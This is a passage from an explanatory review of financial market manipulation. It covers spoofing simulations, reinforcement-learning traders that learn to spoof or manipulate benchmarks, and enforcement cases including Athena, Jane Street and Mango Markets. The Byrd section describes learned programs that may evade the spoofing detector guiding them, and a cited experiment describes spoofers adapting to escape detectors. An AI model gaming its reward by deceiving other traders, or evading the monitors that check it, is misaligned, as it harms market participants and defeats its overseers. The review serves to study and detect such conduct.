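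Suppose the asset is worth 105 to a buyer. At a price of 99, $T + A$ is 6 and $R$ is 4, so the chance of success is 0.6 and the expected gain is 3.6. At 101 the chance is 0.8 and the expected gain is 3.2, so the buyer offers 99. Now a spoofer places a buy order for 200 units at 100, just behind the best buying price. It doesn't trade, so after a while it counts as 200 failed attempts to buy at 100. The estimated chance at 99 falls to 6 in 210, or about 0.03, and the expected gain to 0.17. The estimate for 101 stays the same, because a failed offer at 100 isn't evidence that a higher one would fail. The spoofer has therefore raised the buyer's offer to 101 without trading, and other learning traders will treat the new offer as further evidence.

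Wang and colleagues simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders under nine combinations of noise and volatility. They ran each market twice with the same random events, once with a spoofer and once without. The spoofer kept a 200-unit buy order one price step behind the best buying price. It raised prices in every setting where some traders learned from the order book, and raised them more in the smaller market. The effect tended to grow where most traders were learners, because they confirmed one another's mistake, and it faded where most traders ignored the book.

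The table gives averages across the settings. A trader's gain includes trading profit and the private benefit of holding the asset. The last two rows come from a separate test in which a manipulator bought one unit, waited 1,000 time steps with or without spoofing, and then sold it.

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Units normally waiting on each side of the book | 12 | 30 |
| Change in total gains of traders who learn from the book | −184 | −238 |
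| Change in total gains of traders who ignore it | +19 | +40 |
| Manipulator's profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Manipulator's profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |

The learners lost more than the others gained. The spoofer made no trades in the first test, so nobody received the difference. The difference came from worthwhile trades that did not happen or went to the wrong traders. The losses were small, about 1% of the possible gains from trade in the smaller market and half that in the larger one.

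Spoofing also added little to the manipulator's profit, about four points in both markets. Most of its profit came from buying below the asset's usual value and selling above it, which worked without spoofing because prices in the model tend to return to that value. Yet conditions for spoofing were ideal, since the false order was many times larger than everything else on its side of the book, and the spoofer could move it instantly, so nobody could ever trade with it. However, the manipulator sold only one unit, while Coscia's programs repeated their cycle tens of thousands of times.

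Learning from the order book makes traders vulnerable to spoofing, so Wang and colleagues tested whether they would stop doing it. They let traders choose among seven strategies that ignore the book and four that learn from it, and looked for an equilibrium, a mix of strategies from which no trader would gain by switching. Without a spoofer, some traders learned from the book in most settings. The exceptions were small markets where the asset's value changed quickly and traders could already observe it fairly well. With a spoofer, fewer traders learned from the book, but in most settings some still did. The information was worth more to them than the losses from being misled, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing.

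An exchange could reduce the problem by showing less of the order book. When Wang and colleagues hid the orders nearest the best prices, spoofing moved prices much less and earned less. Traders who learned from the book generally remained competitive when one or two price levels were hidden, but hiding four could lead many to stop learning from it, especially when the asset's value changed quickly.

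### How liquidity limits the effect

In a liquid market, people can trade large quantities quickly without moving the price much. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, added a market maker to a similar simulation. They created nine levels of liquidity by changing how close the market maker's orders were to the asset's estimated value and to one another. The market also had 12 traders who learned from the order book, 12 who ignored it, and a spoofer with a false buy order for 200 units and a genuine sell order for one.

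Gu and colleagues compared three spoofers that differed only in the price of the genuine order. The first always asked for one price step above the estimated value. The second used a fixed margin, which they chose by searching for the most profitable one in each market. The third used reinforcement learning to choose its margin, but it did not have to discover spoofing because the designers supplied the false order.

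In liquid markets, spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm to the learning traders. The best fixed margin was 10 price steps in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid one. Gu and colleagues give two reasons. First, the market maker's sell orders are evidence that a buyer can succeed at a low price. In the formula above, these orders increase $A$ and offset some of the false order's effect on $R$. Second, the market maker competes with the spoofer's genuine order. If buyers start offering more, they trade first with the market maker, whose selling prices are lower.

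The spoofer that always asked for one step above the estimated value often left the learning traders better off than they would have been without a spoofer, because it kept selling to them at low prices. The spoofer's profits are hard to interpret because Gu and colleagues did not run the same sellers without the false order, so the reported profits include whatever honest selling would have earned. Wang and colleagues did include that comparison in their experiment, and honest trading accounted for most of the profit.

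Coscia was able to spoof in some of the world's most heavily traded futures. His method of accepting a small profit on each trade and trading often resembles the approach that Gu and colleagues found to work best in liquid markets. Speed mattered most in the most liquid market, where a spoofer that updated its orders about every 50 time steps earned 34.5% more than one that updated them about every 167 steps. In the least liquid market, the faster spoofer earned only 12.6% more. The slower spoofer also had more of its false orders filled.

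### Estimating how many orders could be spoofs

Court cases cover only the spoofing that someone caught. Fabre and Challet instead looked for spoofing in four days of orders from December 2024 in Coinbase's two most traded markets, bitcoin for dollars and ether for dollars. They trained a neural network to predict the mid-price's movement over the next second from the recent flow of orders. For each new order, they imagined a trader with a genuine $100 order on the other side of the book. They flagged the new order if, by the network's predictions, it would reduce that trader's expected costs after allowing for the risk that the new order would be filled.

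The method flagged about 31% of 8.6 million large orders, meaning those worth at least 4,500 dollars. This is an estimate of how often a large order could have helped a spoofer, not of how often one was a spoof. The data did not identify traders, so Fabre and Challet could not tell whether the owner of a flagged order had anything to sell, and the genuine order in their test was hypothetical. The test also ignored whether the owner cancelled the order, so it could flag an order from an investor who really wanted to buy and was willing to wait.

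The percentage also depends on the assumed size of the genuine order. A larger genuine order would gain more from the same price movement, with no added risk on the false order, so the method would flag more orders. The network also learned from ordinary trading, where a large buy order may come before a price rise because the trader anticipated it, so a false order of the same size might move the price less than the network predicts.

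Fabre and Challet found that the large flagged orders averaged about 25,000 dollars, against 16,000 for other large orders, and were nearly twice as far from the best price. The price also moved about three times as far in the expected direction in the following second. They take these differences as support for the method. But size and distance are both inputs to the calculation, which selects orders that should move the price, so some of these differences would appear even if nobody was spoofing.

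None of the large flagged orders was at the best price, so Fabre and Challet conclude that spoofers rarely risk placing orders there. Coscia took that risk with the last false order in each half of his Brent cycle. Each set a new best price, and his program cancelled one after 34 milliseconds and the other after 43. The Coinbase calculation assumes that a false order stays on the book for a full second, so it overstates the risk of quoting at the best price for a spoofer that fast.

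## Whether learning programs discover spoofing

People wrote the false orders into both Michael Coscia's programs and Gu and colleagues' simulation. A harder test is to reward a program for profit, tell it nothing about false orders, and see whether it starts placing them. The experiments so far differ in how much help the program got.

### Spoofing as a ready-made option

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, gave their trader the most help. Their model is a grid with two rows and three columns, and each cell is a portfolio with a different mix of two contracts. Buying the first contract moves the trader up, and buying the second moves it right. The trader's goal is to reach the top right cell, but an obstacle blocks the top middle cell because nobody there will sell the second contract. From the top left, an honest trader needs four trades to go around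 it. A "manipulative buy", which stands for a complete spoof, shifts the obstacle to the bottom row and gets the trader to the target in two trades.

Every move, honest or manipulative, carried a penalty of 1, and reaching the target earned a reward of 1. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues computed the best action in each cell with value iteration, which works from complete knowledge of the rules, so the trader did not have to learn by trial and error. With equal penalties, spoofing was among the best actions in most cells.

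When they raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. This figure fits a simple calculation if the trader keeps collecting the reward in every step after reaching the target. With their discount factor of 0.95, the target is worth 20 on arrival. From the top left, the honest route is worth 12.58 and the route with one spoof is worth 17.10 minus the cost of the spoof, so the two are equal at a cost of 4.52. The penalty works because it is slightly more than the trader gains by arriving two trades sooner.

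Higher fees had the same effect on pinging, a legal tactic in which traders send orders and cancel them almost instantly to find hidden offers. Pinging stopped being optimal when its transaction cost rose to 4.91. Some spoofing actions were still optimal even when a false order shifted the obstacle only one time in ten.

The model shows when a trader who already knows how to spoof would choose to do it. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues chose the grid for this purpose, and they acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal in a more complex grid.

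### A market maker with seven actions

In 2023, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked whether a market maker's program would learn to spoof if spoofing was not one of its actions. In each step the program receives

$$u = Y - \alpha q^2 ,$$

where $Y$ is the change in its wealth, counting its inventory at the mid-price, and $q$ is its inventory after the step, which is negative if it has sold more than it owned. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the market maker dislikes holding inventory. The program maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards.

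The program sees its inventory and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The book counts as buy-heavy if the queue imbalance is above one third and sell-heavy if it is below minus one third. There are seven possible actions:

- a limit order to buy or sell one unit at the best price;
- a large limit order to buy or sell at the best price;
- a market order to buy or sell one unit;
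- doing nothing.

Every limit order expires at the end of the step. If one fills, the program earns half the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The mid-price moves up or down at random, regardless of the program's orders, so the program can profit only by making its own orders more likely to fill. Coscia used his false orders in much the same way.

At most one unit of a large order can fill, so a large order has the same immediate expected reward as a small one. The difference comes in the next step. A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy, and it stays that way after the order expires because other traders have placed buy orders in the meantime. Cartea and colleagues estimated from Nasdaq data how likely an order for one share at the best price was to fill within five seconds:

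| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, order to buy | 62.1% | 52.1% | 46.9% |
| Apple, order to sell | 43.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Cisco, order to buy | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Cisco, order to sell | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |

Suppose the program holds two Cisco shares and the order book is sell-heavy. A small sell order has a 6.7% chance of filling. If the program places a large buy order first, the book becomes buy-heavy, and a sell order in the next step has a 17.7% chance of filling. The risk is an 18.5% chance that the large order fills and leaves the program with three shares. But that purchase also earns half the spread, and the program can now sell more quickly.

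If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the program can repeatedly place a large buy order in a sell-heavy book, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then place a large sell order. Each order has about an 18% chance of filling, compared with 10% in a neutral book.

### The testable condition

Let $p^b$ be the probability that a buy order fills and $p^a$ the probability that a sell order fills, with subscripts for buy-heavy (BH) and sell-heavy (SH) books. The main conditions are

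$$p^b_{BH} < p^a_{BH} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p^a_{SH} < p^b_{SH} .$$

Cartea and colleagues prove that, for a range of $\alpha$, the best strategy includes the manipulative sequence if three conditions hold. Sell orders must fill more easily than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less easily in a sell-heavy one. The probability that each type of order fills must rise or fall steadily from one kind of book to the next. Large orders must also reliably tilt the book. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that fails them may still reward manipulation.

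Whether the program manipulates depends on the market maker's tolerance of inventory, which falls as $\alpha$ rises. For a program that owns shares, the best action can change up to four times as $\alpha$ rises, from a small buy order to a large buy order, a large sell order, a small sell order and finally a market order to sell. Manipulation requires a large buy order followed by a sell order, so $\alpha$ has to be low enough for the program to risk buying more. Above a certain value of $\alpha$, a program that holds inventory never manipulates, because an accidental fill would leave it with too much inventory. A narrower spread also shrinks the range of $\alpha$ in which the program manipulates, and with no spread the program gains nothing from limit orders.

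Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers in the same Amazon order book, one ten times as averse to holding inventory as the other. Both started with no inventory and acted every five seconds. Over 50 steps, the more averse one averaged 24.9 manipulative sequences and the other 26.3, so this tenfold difference in aversion had little effect on how often the sequences occurred.

### What the Nasdaq data show

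Cartea and colleagues tested the two main conditions on six stocks (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) in April 2023, using time steps of half a second, one second and five seconds. Both conditions held in all 18 cases. This is good evidence that orders fill more easily when the book is tilted against them, but weaker evidence that a program could profit by tilting the book itself, because the estimates come from books that other people's orders had tilted.

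To make a balanced book buy-heavy, the program would need a buy order larger than the whole queue already waiting on that side, which is about 2,100 shares for Cisco and 115 for Microsoft. The order also has to work reliably. When Cartea and colleagues allowed it to fail sometimes, their result held at failure rates of 20% to 50% for most of the stocks, but only at 4% to 20% for Cisco and Intel.

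The tilt must also outlast the order that caused it. Coscia's programs avoided this problem by keeping the false orders in place until the genuine one had filled. Cartea and colleagues argue that other traders keep the book tilted because more new limit orders join the heavier side. But traders also cancel more orders on that side. Multiplying the paper's average order rates by average order sizes, and subtracting cancellations, shows that in Apple's buy-heavy books the buy side gained about 36 shares a second from limit orders and the sell side about 115. The sell side gained more in the other five stocks too. On average, tilted books were moving back towards balance, so a program that cancelled its large order before its genuine order filled might lose the effect.

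### Innocent actions in a manipulative order

Cartea and colleagues stress that none of the seven actions is manipulative by itself. A large buy order that expires brings no advantage unless a sell order follows to exploit the tilt. A firm could therefore approve every action on the list and still have a program that manipulates the market.

In the model, the large order's only advantage over a small one is that it tilts the book. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a doctoral thesis that revises the model, uses this as evidence that the sequence is manipulative, because a market maker who did not want to tilt the book would have no reason to use a large order. The thesis also reports that manipulation can still arise when more than one unit of the large order can fill.

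García Arenas's thesis also narrows the meaning of spoofing. It counts the sequence as spoofing only if the program's expected future reward is higher when the large order doesn't fill than when it does. Otherwise the large order is the first half of a quick round trip, which García Arenas treats as a separate kind of manipulation. The 2023 paper called both spoofing. In its five-second Amazon example, with two shares in a sell-heavy book, the sequence was optimal only when the program was better off with the order filled, so that example isn't spoofing by the later definition.

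Both versions prove that the best strategy manipulates and assume that the learning program finds it, so neither shows a program discovering the sequence. The assumption is reasonable for a problem this small. With inventories from −5 to 5 there are only 33 states, and Q-learning provably finds the best strategy if it tries every action often enough in a market whose rules don't change. But Cartea and colleagues calculated the strategies directly. When they used Q-learning to let two market makers learn together, they started both programs from estimates that already favored manipulation.

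In the runs with Cisco shares, one-second steps and opposite starting inventories, 4.6% of large orders initially met an opposing large order that cancelled out their effect. After the two programs had learned together, none did, because one program had stopped starting its own sequences and instead exploited the tilt the other created.

### A program that learned by trial and error

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a program from scratch on a simulated stock exchange with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred made random offers around a private valuation, and another 500 bought or sold when the price differed from their own valuation. The other ten were fast traders who predicted price movements from the order book, so a false order could mislead them.

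Byrd first wrote a spoofing strategy by hand to check that it was profitable. It bought stock, placed buy orders slightly below the best price, kept moving them so that they stayed close to that price without being filled, and then sold the stock and cancelled the orders. Byrd then replaced this strategy with a Q-learning program that observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held stock or had open orders. The program could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market, sell its stock, cancel or replace its open orders, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss each time it sold, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

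Byrd trained the program for ten simulated days and tested it on ten more. A restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing made an average of $405 a day. With all six actions, the program made between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its waiting orders. Byrd had also trained a neural network to score sequences of actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The program with all six actions had an average score of 0.755.

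Byrd gave the program some help. One of its six actions, canceling and replacing buy orders, is a step in the handwritten spoofing strategy, and Byrd had checked in advance that spoofing would be profitable. But a patient buyer could use all six actions honestly, and the reward depended only on profit and fees. The program's behavior therefore counts as learned manipulation in a simulation, with less help than in the other two models.

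Nearly all of the money that the order-book readers lost went to the thousand other traders, not to the program. With waiting orders of 2,500 shares, the program made about 62,000 dollars a day, while Byrd's averages imply that the ten readers together lost about 7 million. The program also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when someone traded with its false orders.

### Steering the program away from spoofing

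Byrd trained the recognizer on 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, about 3% of them from the handwritten spoofer. For each action, the recognizer used only whether an order was placed or cancelled and whether that order was to buy or sell. In Byrd's example, a program buys immediately, places three waiting buy orders, sells, and cancels the three orders. This looks like spoofing, but the same eight actions arranged differently can be innocent. On test data, the recognizer missed one spoofing sequence out of about 17,000 and raised 36 false alarms.

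Byrd used the score $\Theta$ to guide the program in two ways. The first, reward shaping, multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by $1-\Theta$, so a profit of 1,000 dollars with a score of 0.9 counted as only 100. The second, reranking, changed how the program chose its actions. The program normally picks an action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Reranking replaces this with

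$$e^{\,Q(s,a)\,(1-\Theta_a)} ,$$

where $\Theta_a$ is the score that the program's recent history would get if it took that action. Suppose the program is choosing between a false order worth 2 and doing nothing, worth 0.5. It normally places the order 82% of the time. If the order would score 0.9 and doing nothing would score 0, this falls to 43%.

The table gives Byrd's average results per day. The last column excludes the fastest order-book reader, which Byrd reported separately.

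| Program | Recognizer score | Program's profit (dollars) | Average result of an order-book reader (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing strategy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Unguided learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

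With guidance, the score fell by 90% or more and the catastrophic losses disappeared, but the program's profit fell by about two thirds. The profit figure for the unguided learner is for waiting orders of 2,500 shares, however. With orders of 1,500 shares, the unguided learner made nearly twice as much.

Byrd concludes that the guided programs made good profits without learning to spoof, but the last column casts doubt on this. Each order-book reader still lost nearly 50 times as much to the guided programs as to the restricted one, and the guided programs earned about 40 times as much as the honest strategy. They may have found another way to mislead the same traders that the recognizer didn't detect. Honest waiting orders may also be very profitable in this market. Byrd did not test an honest strategy that used them, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Running the guided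 programs in a market without order-book readers would help, because any profit from misleading those traders would disappear.

The underlying problem is that Byrd used the same recognizer to guide the program and to judge whether the guidance had worked. A program can lower its score by giving up spoofing or by spoofing in a way that looks different. The recognizer had learned only from variations of one handwritten strategy, and it did not use the price or size of orders, which do much to make a false order convincing. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can discourage only behavior that the recognizer detects, and suggests using several recognizers together.

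The reranking formula treats an action with a score of 1 as if it were worth zero, rather than ruling it out. If an action's estimated value is negative, a high score therefore makes the program more likely to choose it.

Imperfect detectors can still reduce the harm from spoofing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Wang and Wellman in which spoofing could be adapted to evade increasingly good detectors, but the adaptations made it less effective. According to Byrd, the spoofing program in that experiment learned to disguise its activity as market making.

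### Misleading others with real trades

A program that cannot place false orders could still mislead traders who react to orders. Deng and He, in *Strategic trading and manipulation*, simulated a market in which all traders use Q-learning but only some know the asset's current value. The uninformed traders learned to buy after someone placed a market order to buy. When the asset was slightly underpriced, informed traders usually placed limit orders, but if many buy orders were already waiting, they used market orders 0.86 percentage points more often. Sell orders placed soon after these market orders were up to 10.8 percentage points more likely to fill.

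Deng and He interpret this as collusive manipulation, in which informed traders give up some profit to attract uninformed buyers for the informed traders who sell later. But a long queue is also an ordinary reason to use a market order, since a new limit order would have to wait behind the others. Deng and He observe this effect too, and their comparison doesn't separate it from manipulation. The orders were real purchases, so this would not be spoofing even if it was manipulation.

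### The missing live case

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from studies including Byrd's that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". Its examples of programs learning to spoof all come from simulations rather than live markets, as does the pump-and-dump that Tsaknaki and colleagues' program learned.

One reason may be that few programs have been trained under conditions where they could learn to spoof. Cartea and colleagues point out that learning in a live market is expensive because the program has to experiment with real money, so market makers realistically do most or all of the training beforehand. Training on recorded prices would not teach a program to spoof. But if the firm's simulator assumes that large orders shift the balance of the order book, as Cartea and colleagues' model does, the program could learn to spoof in training and do it from its first day of live trading.

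Outsiders would also have trouble recognizing such a case. Public market data is anonymous, as Byrd notes, so nobody can use it to link a large order to the sale that followed. An exchange or regulator that can identify the traders could link the two, but the orders alone would not show whether the program had learned the tactic or a programmer had written it in.

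## Moving the price that settles a contract or values a holding

A trader who pushes a price up by buying, or moves it with false orders, earns nothing until a later trade at the distorted price. Someone who already stands to gain from a change in the price may not need that later trade. A reference price is a published price, such as a day's closing price, that people use to settle contracts or value holdings. Funds value their holdings at closing prices, stock index options pay out according to the level of the index on a given day, and lenders value borrowers' collateral at market prices.

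Reference prices are attractive targets for manipulation because a small trade can move a price that applies to a large position. Zhang (2019) notes that the volume of contracts settled at a reference price is often much larger than the volume of trades that determine it. Huberman and Stanzl's conditions on price impact don't rule out this manipulation, because they cover only round trips.

### When the gain is real

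Suppose someone holds 10,000 shares priced at $100 each. Just before the market closes, the holder buys 500 more, and each share bought adds $0.001 to the price. The closing price is $100.50, so the recorded value of the original 10,000 shares rises by $5,000. The holder paid an average of $100.25 for each new share, or $125 more in total than at the starting price.

In general, if the holder has $H$ shares, buys $n$ more and moves the price by $\theta$ per share, then

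$$\text{recorded gain} = H\theta n, \qquad \text{overpayment} = \tfrac12\theta n^2 .$$

The gain is $2H/n$ times the overpayment, or 40 times in this example. The ratio is highest for small purchases and doesn't depend on $\theta$.

The gain is real if somebody pays out money based on the closing price. A contract that pays the closing value of 10,000 shares would pay $5,000 more, even if the price fell back to $100 the next morning. Similarly, a fund manager whose bonus is 10% of the recorded gain makes $500, while the fund's investors bear the $125.

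The gain vanishes if the holder has to sell the shares. Suppose each share sold lowers the price by $0.001. Without the extra purchase, selling 10,000 shares from a price of $100 would bring in $950,000. With it, selling 10,500 shares from $100.50 brings in $1,000,125, and subtracting the $50,125 paid for the new shares leaves $950,000 again. If the price falls back before the sale, the holder ends up worse off than if it had not bought the extra shares.

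A trading program can be in the same position as the fund manager. Cheridito and Weiss's market maker has a reward that values leftover holdings at the final mid-price, so it can benefit from a high final price without selling anything.

### Athena and the last two seconds of trading

Between June and December 2009, Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm, used a program to push the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq stocks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm in October 2014 and described the case as the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm (SEC, 2014).

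Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction that fills closing orders at a single price, near the price just before trading ends. Ten minutes before the close, the exchange starts publishing how far buy orders for the auction exceed sell orders, or the reverse. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, Athena would place an order to sell in the auction and then buy the shares it needed in ordinary trading. This can be useful, since it supplies shares to buyers who would otherwise go without.

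Athena's program, Gravy, concentrated the purchases in the last two seconds. Suppose Athena had arranged to sell 10,000 shares in the auction, and its last-second purchases raised the price from $20.00 to $20.10. It would pay about $20.05 per share on average and sell at about $20.10, for a profit of about $500. If it had sold the shares in ordinary trading, its sales would have pushed the price back down and removed the profit. In the auction, the buyers had already placed their orders, so Athena could sell all of the shares at the raised price.

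The plan depended on Athena's auction orders being filled, and the SEC found that more than 98% of them were at least partly filled. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the firm also accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks in the final seconds. Internal emails called this "owning the game". After the trades once failed to move the price, a manager told colleagues to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size".

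Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. The emails make this a clear case of programmed manipulation because they show that Athena's staff knew the program moved prices, wanted it to, and adjusted it when it failed.

### Jane Street and the Indian options market

Jane Street, an American trading firm, made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). On July 3, 2025, India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused four of the firm's companies of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. SEBI temporarily barred the companies from trading and ordered them to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, then worth about $570 million, as unlawful gains. The order is interim, meaning SEBI issued it before finishing its investigation.

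The case concerns 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025 on which index options expired, according to Kansal (2025) in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*. An index option pays its owner if the index finishes above, or below, a set level. The news service Informist reports at least three more days on which the firm allegedly manipulated the Nifty 50, a broader index.

SEBI alleges that on 15 of the Bank Nifty days, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which raised the index. Meanwhile it traded options at prices that reflected the raised index, building a much larger position that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, which lowered the index and made the options position more valuable. On the other days, according to SEBI, it traded heavily in one direction near the end of the session to move the closing level.

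SiliconIndia's *SEBI Bars Jane Street, Orders Rs 4,843 Crore Deposit* gives SEBI's figures for January 17, 2024, the main example in the order. The options figures are expressed as equivalent amounts of the index.

| Alleged activity on January 17, 2024 | Billions of rupees |
|---|---|
| Morning purchases of bank shares and futures | 43.7 |
| Options position built in the morning, betting on a fall | 321.2 |
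| Later sales of shares and futures | 53.7 |
| Largest options position during the day | 466.2 |
| Net gain for the day | 6.7 |

Moneylife, an Indian financial magazine, reports that 292 billion rupees' worth of the 12 bank stocks changed hands that day. Turnover in Bank Nifty options was equivalent to 103 trillion rupees, 353 times as much.

Jane Street denies manipulating the market and has described its trades as arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is more expensive. If options traders were paying more for the index than its shares cost, an arbitrageur would buy the shares and sell the index through options, as Jane Street did that morning. An arbitrageur would also expect to lose money on one side of the trade when it made money on the other, so losses on the shares aren't by themselves evidence of manipulation.

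The morning options position was more than seven times the size of the share and futures purchases, which is harder to explain as arbitrage. An arbitrageur normally matches the two sides so that it earns the price gap whichever way the market moves. It also wants its purchases to move prices as little as possible, because any rise makes them more expensive. With so much more in options, a trader could gain more from moving the index than it lost on the shares. But a firm may also hold unmatched options because it expects the market to fall.

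The size of the profit is weak evidence of how much of it came from manipulation. The morning purchases were about 4% of the day's turnover in the shares, their futures and index futures combined. By the square-root formula that Sato and Kanazawa measured in Tokyo, an order of that size shifts the price by about 17% of a typical day's movement. If the index typically moves 1% a day, that shift is worth around 0.5 billion rupees on the morning's options position, far less than the reported gain of 6.7 billion. The estimate is crude because it leaves out the afternoon sales and because buying quickly probably has a larger effect. Still, most of the gain could have come from a fall that Jane Street predicted or was lucky to catch.

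A program rewarded for its combined profit in both markets would have no reason to stop at arbitrage and avoid manipulation. The two can involve the same trades in the same order and differ only in the size and timing of those trades.

In July 2025 Jane Street deposited the money and SEBI lifted the trading bar, but SEBI kept an order against manipulative trading in force, according to its *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). Jane Street then appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that earlier reviews by the exchange and by SEBI itself had cleared its trading, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the firm's lawyer told the tribunal that the bank shares had risen or fallen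 regardless of what the firm did, and had sometimes risen while it was selling.

That last argument is inconclusive, because shares can rise while someone sells and still rise less than they would have otherwise. SEBI faces the same difficulty in showing that the trades moved the index, since nobody can observe what the index would have done without them.

The appeal has so far been about evidence. Jane Street wants complete order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" and said the other traders' identities were irrelevant because it does not allege that they colluded. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing the dispute over the records on October 21, 2026, and reserved its decision.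 Neither SEBI nor the tribunal has made a final finding on whether the firm manipulated the index. As of early October, Jane Street had not resumed trading in India.

SEBI has since made a similar accusation against two much smaller related companies. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of less heavily traded stocks and profited through options.

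### Mango Markets and borrowing against a price

Borrowing is another way to turn a recorded gain into cash without selling. Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange and lender that ran as software on a blockchain. The software valued a customer's assets at market prices and let the customer borrow other people's deposits against the total, without anyone reviewing the loan.

On October 11, 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango and put about $5 million in each. One account sold the other nearly half a billion futures on MNGO, Mango's own token, which was worth about four cents. If the price changed, one account would gain exactly what the other lost, but the software assessed each account separately.

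Eisenberg then bought MNGO tokens on the exchanges that supplied Mango's price data. Few people traded the token, so the purchases raised its price more than tenfold in about half an hour. The winning account held nearly half a billion futures, so every extra cent on the price added almost $5 million to its paper profit. Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million against that profit and withdrew it, which took most of what other customers had deposited. When the price collapsed, the collateral became nearly worthless, so Eisenberg had no reason to repay the loan and could abandon both accounts.

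A few million dollars of purchases had pushed MNGO to its peak price, so nobody could have sold half a billion MNGO futures at that price. The software still used it to value the whole position. A cautious human lender might have wondered why the token's price had risen tenfold within half an hour.

Eisenberg said publicly that the trades were legal and used the platform as designed, and he later returned about $67 million under an agreement with Mango's token holders. A New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He threw out the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the case had too little connection to New York to be tried there. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made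 a false statement to Mango, which had no rule against manipulating prices and did not require borrowers to promise repayment.

The rulings therefore did not decide whether Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO. He planned the scheme himself, so the case shows how a person can manipulate prices to exploit a program that relies on them, not how a program might learn to manipulate prices.

### A simulated trader with a stake in the average price

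Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market in which one trader had a stake in a benchmark, another name for a reference price. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price, meaning the average price of all units traded during the session. The trader's total payoff was

$$V = V_{\text{market}} + \psi\,\beta ,$$

where $V_{\text{market}}$ is its gain from trading, $\beta$ is the benchmark and $\psi$ is its stake. Shearer and colleagues set the stake at 40 or −40 units, so the trader wanted the benchmark either to rise or to fall. It could hold at most 10 units of the asset itself.

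Ten other traders had no stake in the benchmark. Each entered the market about 50 times in a session and offered to buy or sell one unit, at a price based on an estimate of the asset's value and a random profit margin. The manipulator did the same, but it added a fixed amount to every price if it wanted a higher benchmark and subtracted that amount if it wanted a lower one. It therefore bought at prices that were too high, or sold at prices that were too low.

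Shearer and colleagues gave the manipulator a choice of five amounts, from 0 to 5,000, for an asset worth about 100,000 on average. They looked for equilibria under three combinations of price volatility and uncertainty about the asset's value. In all three, the manipulator chose 2,500, about 2.5% of the asset's average value. The benchmark would normally move by less, because it also included trades between other traders.

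The manipulator lost money in the market but gained more from its benchmark contract. The ten other traders also gained, because the manipulator gave them better prices. Someone outside the market, on the other side of the benchmark contract, would lose whatever the manipulator gained from it. The total gains from trade also fell, because the manipulator's prices encouraged people to make trades that would not otherwise have been worthwhile.

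In this first version, the manipulator only chose from a list of ready-made strategies. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies that the manipulator learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. They report the same overall pattern, in which the manipulator gave up trading profit to gain more from the benchmark, other traders in the market benefited, and outsiders with the opposite stake lost.

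The learned strategies are evidence of the third grade, manipulation that a program found in a simulation from its payoff alone. This is less surprising than learning to spoof. A spoofer has to learn that a false order makes a later trade more profitable, whereas here the payoff includes the benchmark directly and the program's own trades are part of the average. The manipulation also does not require the unusual price impact that made pump-and-dump profitable in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulation, since a large enough stake can be enough.

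### Averages, auctions and limits on positions

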